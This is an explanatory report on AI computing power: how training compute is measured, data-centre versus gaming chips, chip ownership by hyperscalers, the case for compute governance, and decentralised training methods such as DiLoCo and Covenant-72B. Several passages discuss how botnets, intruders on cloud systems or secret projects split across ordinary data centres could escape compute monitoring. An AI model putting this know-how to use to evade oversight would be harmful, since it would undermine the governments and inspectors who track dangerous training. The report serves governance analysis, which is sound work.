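# Computing power in large clouds and in home computers: AI misuse, botnets and governance

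## Why it matters where computing power sits and who owns it

Computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), usually shortened to "compute", comes from chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The most powerful of these chips sit in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates in *AI Chip Owners* that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known in the industry as hyperscalers, own most of the world's stock. Hundreds of millions of weaker graphics chips sit in home computers, where people mostly use them to play games, but they can also run AI software. Where the chips are and who owns them affect who can build advanced AI and how much of that work a government can see or stop.

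### Training, inference and how to count them

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. A computer combines these numbers with an input to produce an output. During training, the computer runs text through the network, compares the predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this many times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and nobody can take the copies back.

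Training a model takes far more compute than generating one answer. But so many people use the models that running them (inference) already took up most AI compute by early 2024, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues noted in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Researchers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

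C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter first takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

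In 2024, for example, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on several continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, the figure also given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The H100, a data-centre chip from the US company NVIDIA, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30 per cent of that speed, the share that Epoch AI assumes for a large site, a single H100 would need more than six years to complete the training. A thousand of them would need a little over two days if they never had to wait for one another.

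The 6ND formula covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, that phase once made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute. Developers now also rely heavily on later phases, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. 6ND therefore probably underestimates the total training compute of a recent model.

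The strongest models take far more compute to train than INTELLECT-1 did. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly a thousand times as much as the largest models trained over the internet. But advancing the frontier does not always require that much. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That limit is still about 1,700 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

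### How a data-centre chip differs from a gaming card

A consumer GPU (graphics processing unit) and a data-centre chip do the same kind of arithmetic. The table compares the H100 with the GeForce RTX 5090, which was the fastest gaming card in early 2026 according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super*. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists speeds that assume "sparsity", a feature that skips zeros and doubles the listed speed. The table uses the "dense" figures, which exclude sparsity and which Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives for 16-bit numbers. The gaming card's figures come from a 2025 NVIDIA white paper and the product page, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*.

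| | H100 (data centre) | RTX 5090 (home) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 838 trillion FLOP/s (419 in a more exact mode) |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 3.35 TB per second | 1.79 TB per second |
| Direct link to other chips | NVLink, 900 GB per second | No NVLink |
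| Maximum power | 700 W | 575 W |

An H100 is about five times as fast as a gaming card in 16-bit arithmetic and has two and a half times as much memory. The difference in connection speed is much larger. H100s in one server exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, while gaming cards in different homes depend on household broadband. Epoch AI puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second, which is roughly 100,000 times slower.

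Most home computers also have much weaker graphics hardware than an RTX 5090. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card of the same generation, reaches 61.7 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and has 12 GB of memory. Data centres, meanwhile, have moved to newer chips than the H100. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with 20 TB of graphics memory in total, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 GB of usable memory per chip.

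To add up such different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 and an RTX 5070 as about one eighth. The unit overstates what gaming cards could add to a training run. In 16-bit arithmetic, which much training still relies on, an RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the speed of an H100 and an RTX 5070 about a sixteenth. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips. A million RTX 5070s would count as some 125,000 H100-equivalents, but they could not do the work of a data centre with 125,000 H100s.

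### Why training needs fast links and inference often does not

Data parallelism is the most common way to split up a training run. Each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the text. After every batch, the copies exchange their proposed changes and average them before starting the next batch. This happens several times per second in a conventional data centre, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains.

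*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example of how much time chips spend waiting for updates to be exchanged. If computing a batch takes four seconds and the exchange takes one, the chips wait a fifth of the time. Over the public internet the exchange might take sixty seconds, and the chips would then compute only 6.25 per cent of the time. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, a model with 671 billion parameters is trained in the ordinary way over home connections. Each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. People train models over the internet only because newer methods exchange updates just once every few hundred steps, which in the example from Kryś and colleagues raises the share of time spent computing above 97 per cent.

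Moving data limits training even inside data centres, because the more chips take part in one run, the more data has to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the technology of the time.

Copies of a model don't need to exchange data during inference, so they can run on opposite sides of the world. A chip can run a copy on its own if the copy fits into its memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB and fits on an RTX 5090, while one with 671 billion takes up more than 1,300 GB and fits on no single chip mentioned so far. Storing each weight with fewer bits reduces the memory needed considerably. Kryś and colleagues point out that one Apple M3 Ultra machine, with up to 512 GB of memory, can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model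 with 671 billion parameters. When several chips share one copy, they pass intermediate results to each other for every token, so fast links matter again. Companies that serve millions of people need many copies, so they run their models in data centres even when one copy would fit on a single chip.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The model may generate a thousand attempts for each change to its weights, and generating attempts is just inference. A contributor's machine doesn't need the memory that a full training step requires, and the text and scores it sends back are small. Kryś and colleagues conclude that consumer hardware on ordinary internet connections can do this part of the work. The line between machines that can train a model and machines that can only run a finished one is therefore less sharp than it was a few years ago.

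### One site, several sites or many owners

Until recently, a single company usually trained a model in one large data centre. Kryś and colleagues give Grok 3 as an example. Such data centres are still growing, and the record for computing capacity in one of them has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

In distributed training, one operator trains a model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. The main motive is electricity. The largest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts pointed to 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. Fast fibre-optic cables between the sites carry much of the data that would otherwise travel through cables inside a single hall. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt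 run over a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI calls this "decentralized", a loose use of the word that Kryś and colleagues set out to correct. One known company still owns and controls all the sites, however many there are.

In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their machines over the internet to train one model, as with INTELLECT-1. Kryś and colleagues define it strictly, as training without any central coordinating body, but concede that no project fully meets that definition. In practice, some organisation still starts the run and keeps track of the machines, so a regulator would have someone to contact. That could change with a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines would check each other's work by cryptographic proof and carry on when some dropped out. There would then be no obvious place to shut down the training.

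A botnet is a network of machines that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely without their owners' consent. The software typically gets in through an unpatched flaw, a weak password or a file that the owner opens. It then connects to the operator, directly or through other infected machines, and carries out the operator's commands. The owner may notice nothing except a slower computer. Criminals have long used botnets to send spam, flood websites with traffic and mine cryptocurrency. A botnet of home computers used for AI would be much like decentralised training without the owners' consent. It would have the same gaming cards and slow connections, and it would lose a machine whenever an owner turned one off or removed the malware.

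### The case for governing AI through chips

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, set out the basic argument for compute governance in February 2024. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the finished model are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and while one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

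The argument rests on four properties of computing power. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in big buildings that consume a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse access or unplug it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. The supply is also concentrated. At the time, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that TSMC depended on, and NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer capacity towards uses it favours, or to enforce rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add that renting gives finer control than selling,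 because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment but nobody can recall an exported chip.

Sastry and colleagues expected rules on harmful uses as well as control over large training sites, but thought rules on use would be too weak alone, because a single copy of a model runs on so little compute that nobody can reliably find every copy. Control over large training sites comes too late for a model once its weights have spread.

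Small machines are the weak point of the scheme, partly because Sastry and colleagues wanted to exclude small-scale compute to protect privacy. They did not expect chips in devices such as smartphones to suit the most powerful models, or any one actor to gain control of most of those chips. They also wrote that any chip owner, such as a data-centre operator, can easily expel hackers after detecting them, for example by monitoring energy and compute use. That is plausible for a company with a security team, but much less so for a family with one gaming computer.

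Events have since weakened another part of the case, the use of training compute to identify dangerous models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how regulators were turning to compute thresholds because larger training runs had kept producing more capable models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required US companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in early 2024 no publicly known model had reached that line. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have stayed under it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw this as very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest Claude models having used more. The worry is reasonable as far as the specific threshold goes, but 10²⁶ operations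 would still keep ten thousand H100s busy for about a year at 30 per cent of their peak speed, and an installation like that is hard to hide.

An opposing worry is that concentrating chips gives a few owners too much power. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their own proposal, since requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute could shut out competitors and help established companies shape the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their compute, and one of Anthropic's main suppliers, Google, is also a rival. University researchers have fallen far behind industry. In an older forecast, CNAS, a US think tank, said rising costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier, even as capabilities spread quickly behind it.

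Supporters of decentralised training say it would let people own models collectively, so that no hyperscaler could withhold them. Kryś and colleagues take the idea seriously but expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, because these companies can adopt any improvement in training methods and also own far more chips. If they are right, decentralised training will for now do little to reduce the hyperscalers' power over the most advanced models, and it will pose little danger at that level. Both conclusions would have to change if it began to produce much stronger models.

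A good deal therefore depends on facts that differ from case to case. One is which AI models someone can train or run on a given set of chips, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as speed. Another is what an attacker would gain by taking over those chips. A third is whom a rule can reach in practice: the chip maker, the cloud company, the developer, or the millions of people who own gaming computers.

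## The fleets of five US companies and the developers that rent them

### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of that computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from Google's own TPU chips. The other four companies rely mainly on NVIDIA chips.

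All other owners have much smaller fleets. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI had about 550,000. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the total. That figure excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which the US restricted in November 2026, and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, possibly more than Chinese buyers had obtained from NVIDIA through official channels since 2022. Most of the remaining chips probably belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies.

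Owners rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI starts from the AI chip revenue that NVIDIA reports every quarter. It estimates how much of that revenue came from each chip model, then divides by the model's typical price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, to get the number sold. It then assigns the chips to owners according to their shares of NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent and Meta for 11 per cent in 2024. Epoch AI checks such shares against what the companies say they invested. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, the proportion of Meta's investment going to NVIDIA would have fallen even though AI spending was booming, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 per cent.

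A dollar also buys a hyperscaler more chips than it buys a small customer. Let h be the hyperscalers' share of the market and d their discount. The average price is then (1 − hd) times the full price, while a hyperscaler pays (1 − d) times the full price. The number of chips it gets per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, hyperscalers get 3 to 6 per cent more chips than an estimate based only on their spending would give.

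NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The split among owners is less certain than these totals, especially for Oracle. Epoch AI also counts chips when their maker books the sale, which can be months before they run in a data centre, and it credits some jointly owned sites to a single company. These problems are too small to bring the five companies' share below half, which would require Epoch AI to have overcounted their chips by more than 4 million H100-equivalents.

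The figures by owner run only to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become 40 million by the end of July 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 large sites, some under construction, had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27 per cent of the compute deployed worldwide. That would put the total at around 44 million, though this estimate is rough because some of the sites are unfinished.

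The five companies' share may not keep rising at the same pace. In the quarter ending in January 2026, NVIDIA's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs, which Epoch AI expects it to own rather than rent. The gigawatt planned for 2026 would consist of about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 per cent of that year's expected TPU production.

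### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has taken over.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
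|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which has many outside customers. Meta needs a large part of its fleet for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

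The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold by then were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that number at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install, which makes the developers' share 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, the number falls to 12 million and the share rises to about half. Less advanced language models, open-weight models, image and video generators, robotics and recommendation systems probably used much of the rest.

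The leading developers' share is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, start with 20 per cent of the total and keep outgrowing the world's stock by the same margin. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches some 80 per cent within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but Anthropic's spending is rising in line with such growth. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's bill for computing power and the facilities around it at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times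 a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock must eventually slow too, and a developer that keeps quadrupling its compute will sooner reach the point where others have no chips left for it to take over.

### The uncounted chips in homes

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of all these totals. They bring NVIDIA much less money than data centres, which have provided more than 80 per cent of its revenue since 2024, and typically 88 per cent in that year.

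NVIDIA's revenue gives a rough estimate of the number of graphics chips in homes. Its data-centre revenue in the year to January 2025 was $115 billion. If that was 88 per cent of the total, its other products, including gaming cards, brought in about $16 billion. At an assumed $400 per chip, this would be at most 40 million chips a year, or 200 million over five years at the same rate. The true number could easily be half or double that. Some of the $16 billion came from products other than graphics cards, such as chips for cars, but other companies also sell graphics chips, and many people keep a card for longer than five years.

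The combined power of home chips is even harder to estimate. If 200 million of them were on average as fast as an RTX 5070, they would equal 25 million H100s by Epoch AI's measure, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the average chip were a tenth as fast, which is plausible given how many people own old or cheap cards, they would equal 2.5 million, or half of Google's fleet. Both figures halve in 16-bit arithmetic. Even 25 million is well below the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents that data centres probably had by the summer of 2026.

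### What a frontier training run needs in 2026

The leading companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is unusually informative. Anthropic added that many took considerably less. According to a clarification that backslashN linked to, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the pre-training that the 6ND formula counts.

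A FLOP total can be converted into a number of chips and a cost. An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The costs below use Epoch AI's assumed 2025 rent of $2 an hour for an H100. Rents have since risen by about 30 per cent.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,300 | $19 million |
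| 10²⁶ FLOP | 43,000 | $190 million |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 130,000 | $560 million |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 650,000 | $2.8 billion |

The two largest sizes are guesses by Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who commented on backslashN's post. He used 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 models, so his other figures may also be too high.

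A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 0.2 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. CoreWeave could do it with a twentieth of its fleet. Tesla, which develops self-driving cars but no leading language model, said in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, nearly three times as many as the run needs. Many large companies and most governments could also afford to rent the chips for $190 million. By these measures, probably dozens of organisations could get enough hardware to train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models.

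But hardware for one training run isn't enough to become a frontier developer. Companies run many experiments before the final run, and Epoch AI found that these experiments and other research took up most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Methods also matter a lot. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Another company might therefore need well over 10²⁶ FLOP to match a given Claude model.

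Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan used these figures to show how much reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, can add. A newcomer who could afford the same pre-training run but didn't know how to carry out the later phases would end up with a weaker model.

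Such advantages fade as training gets cheaper. In its older forecast, CNAS expected the cost of training a model of a given capability to fall about a thousandfold within five years, or by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $190 million in 2026 would cost under $50 million in 2027 and about $12 million in 2028.

Home computers together have enough raw speed for a run of this size. In 16-bit arithmetic, 43,000 H100s have the same peak speed as about 700,000 RTX 5070s, a small fraction of the graphics chips in homes. Limited memory and slow connections hold home computers back.

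### Dependence, prices and very large sites

A developer that rents its chips depends on companies with interests of their own. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from xAI, a direct competitor. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium, which would suggest that the owners of chips have considerable bargaining power when chips are scarce.

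OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest renters, have protected themselves fairly well against dependence on any single cloud provider. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has contracts with Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI. If one hyperscaler refused to renew its contract with either developer, that developer would face serious delays but probably wouldn't go out of business. Cloud providers can depend on developers too. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and by Epoch AI's estimates, about half of the NVIDIA computing power that Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to a single campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI.

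Smaller customers, such as universities and start-ups, face higher rents and shortages first because they can't sign contracts worth billions to reserve capacity years ahead. Epoch AI attributes this year's increase in rents mainly to the rapid expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Emberson and Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. Neither finding is evidence that the hyperscalers are holding back capacity to raise prices. But in a shortage, the owners of the chips can choose which customers to serve, and three of the largest owners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop AI models.

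NVIDIA supports smaller cloud companies, in some cases by investing in them, because it doesn't want a few powerful buyers to dominate its market. This support helps explain why companies like CoreWeave grew so quickly, but it doesn't reduce the industry's dependence on NVIDIA, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute.

Large sites add a physical risk. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, around two-fifths of the compute that Anthropic used. Almost 90 per cent of xAI's compute was in its two data centres in Memphis. A fire, a long power cut or an attack at one of these places could have halted much of a developer's work for months. The developer would mostly lose capacity, because it can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. The world's supply is less exposed, because AI compute is far less concentrated by location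 than by ownership. Rainier held about 2.5 per cent of all the AI compute sold by then, and the 60 or so sites in Liang's report have an average capacity of about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

An intruder who gained control of a hyperscaler's systems could use its chips without being at any of these sites. One per cent of Google's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 50,000 H100-equivalents, roughly enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three months. A theft of that size would be very hard to hide, because Google would be paying for the electricity and turning away customers who wanted the same capacity. Stealing a finished model, or using a few hundred chips for a short time, would be much easier.

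### Whether few owners are easier to inspect

Defenders of concentrated compute can point out that a government has few companies to supervise. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, all US companies, owned almost four-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They have security staff and customer records, and they stand to lose a great deal if they break the law. A government could never supervise tens of millions of households with gaming cards in the same way, and few people would want it to try.

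A government can know which few companies own the chips and still know little about how the chips are used. Epoch AI has studied Google's fleet in detail but can't say whether DeepMind uses 1 million H100-equivalents or 2.5 million. Outside estimates of the compute behind Claude were typically too high, even though Anthropic rented most of its chips from two well-known companies. Inspectors with legal powers could close much of this gap by demanding records that analysts never see.

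The remaining fifth of the world's compute matters more the smaller a dangerous training run can be. At the end of 2025, owners other than the seven US companies and China had more than 3 million H100-equivalents, enough raw computing power for dozens of simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies had about another million. The low and high ends of the estimate for smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which would be enough for 30 such runs. A second commenter on backslashN's LessWrong post, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, a proposal for an international pause in AI development, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

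Inspectors can still detect a large project by its electricity use. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and the equipment around it draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so 43,000 of them need over 60 megawatts, as much as some 50,000 American homes. An inspector could look for a site like that without knowing who owned it. The project would be harder to find if its owner divided the chips among several ordinary data centres and accepted slower training. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 6 megawatts for three months, and a site of that size attracts little attention.

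## Covenant-72B and other models trained over the internet

A project that spreads its chips over many places is harder to find, but slow connections hold it back. Epoch AI worked out its figure of 5,000 years for ordinary training over home broadband from the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and changed the weights after every 63 million or so, which makes about 235,000 changes. In ordinary data parallelism, each machine has to send one number per parameter for every change and receive one back. At 32 bits per number and 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes

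(2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32) / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

Eight days multiplied by 235,000 is a little over 5,000 years. More machines wouldn't shorten this, because each would still have to send and receive the full set of numbers. If each exchange could take at most ten minutes, the largest model people could train this way would have about 600 million parameters.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

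The biggest saving comes from exchanging updates less often. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented DiLoCo, a method for doing this. Every node starts from the same weights and trains on its own text for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the change in its weights. The nodes average these changes, apply the average to the weights they started from, and begin the next round from the result. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo worked with up to 500 local steps per exchange, with only a small loss in quality. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the transfer time for DeepSeek-V3 from 5,000 years to 10.

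Nodes can also make each exchange smaller. Rounding every number from 32 bits to 4 reduces the data eightfold and would cut the 10 years to 15 months. A node can go further and send only the largest changes. Discarding the rest would slow the model's learning, because small changes that point the same way in every round add up. With a technique called error feedback, the node records what it hasn't sent and adds it to the next update.

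Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these ideas to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Their method, SparseLoCo, uses 30 local steps per round. Let Δ be the change in a node's weights during a round and e its record of unsent changes. The node sends

s = the largest values of (0.95e + Δ), rounded to 2 bits

and its new record is 0.95e + Δ − s. To choose the largest values, the node divides its numbers into blocks of 4,096 and picks 64 from each. Every chosen number takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. Compared with sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each, the data shrinks by a factor of

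(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

An update that would have taken up 288 GB then takes up about 2 GB.

Transfers add no time to training if the chips keep working during them. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, synchronises one part of the model at a time while the nodes continue training. Epoch AI estimates that combining this schedule with 4-bit rounding and less frequent exchanges reduces the demands on the connection by a factor of 100.

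### Splitting a model between machines

DiLoCo and its successors assume that every node can hold the whole model. Training needs much more memory than inference, because a node also stores the proposed change to each weight and running averages of past changes. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs over 1.1 TB, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s.

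Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem by giving each node only a few of the model's layers, the successive steps in which a neural network processes its input. Each node takes the previous node's output, runs it through its own layers and passes the result on. After the last layer, the corrections go back through the nodes in reverse order.

When a model's layers are split across nodes, each node must send its output to the next. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters from the start-up Pluralis Research. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, each layer produces some 4,000 numbers per token, or 67 MB per layer. Sending this over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about five seconds, or almost three minutes in total if each of the 32 layers is on a different node. Training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes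 through the model.

Pluralis made this traffic about 100 times smaller by changing the design of the model. It restricts what each layer can add to the intermediate results, so that a short list of numbers describes the addition completely. In a later Pluralis model that uses 5,120 numbers per token, a node sends about 51 numbers, from which the next node reconstructs all 5,120 exactly. The restriction makes the model less flexible, leaving 8.6 billion adjustable parameters in a design that would otherwise have about 12 billion.

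Larger models suit pipeline parallelism better. Doubling how many numbers represent each token doubles the traffic between nodes but quadruples each layer's computation, so the nodes spend a smaller share of their time on transfers. However, if each node has little memory, a larger model needs more nodes in a row, and every extra node adds delay.

### What more nodes cost in quality

With DiLoCo, the model gets worse as the number of nodes rises. Epoch AI takes from experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025) that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with N nodes loses a factor of

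1.5^(log N / log 8)

For 10,000 nodes, the exponent is 4.43, so the developer would need about six times as many operations as a data centre to get an equally good model.

That extrapolation goes more than a thousandfold beyond the measurements, so the true loss could be much larger or smaller. Covenant-72B doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because its developers never combined updates from more than 20 nodes in one round. The formula gives a loss of 1.8 for 20 nodes. A project can limit the loss by using a few powerful nodes instead of many weak ones, but this favours people with data-centre servers over people with gaming cards.

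Epoch AI still considers much larger runs technically feasible. Its estimate starts from INTELLECT-1, whose nodes exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would let the same connections handle a model eight times as large. The amount of training text should grow in proportion to the model, so the run would use 64 times as much compute. Transferring data while the nodes compute would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise the total from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 15 per cent of 10²⁶. No project has yet tested them all together at that scale.

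### Runs on data-centre chips

The best-known models trained over the internet were trained on very different hardware. The table shows four runs that trained a model from scratch. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for Pluralis-8B. The FLOP totals for Node-0 and Covenant-72B are calculated with the 6ND formula. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

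| | INTELLECT-1 | Node-0 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year completed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 7.5 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 36 billion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Participants | Up to 14 approved nodes at once | 303 volunteers | At least 70 in total, about 17 at once | 330 outside nodes in total, about 60 at once |
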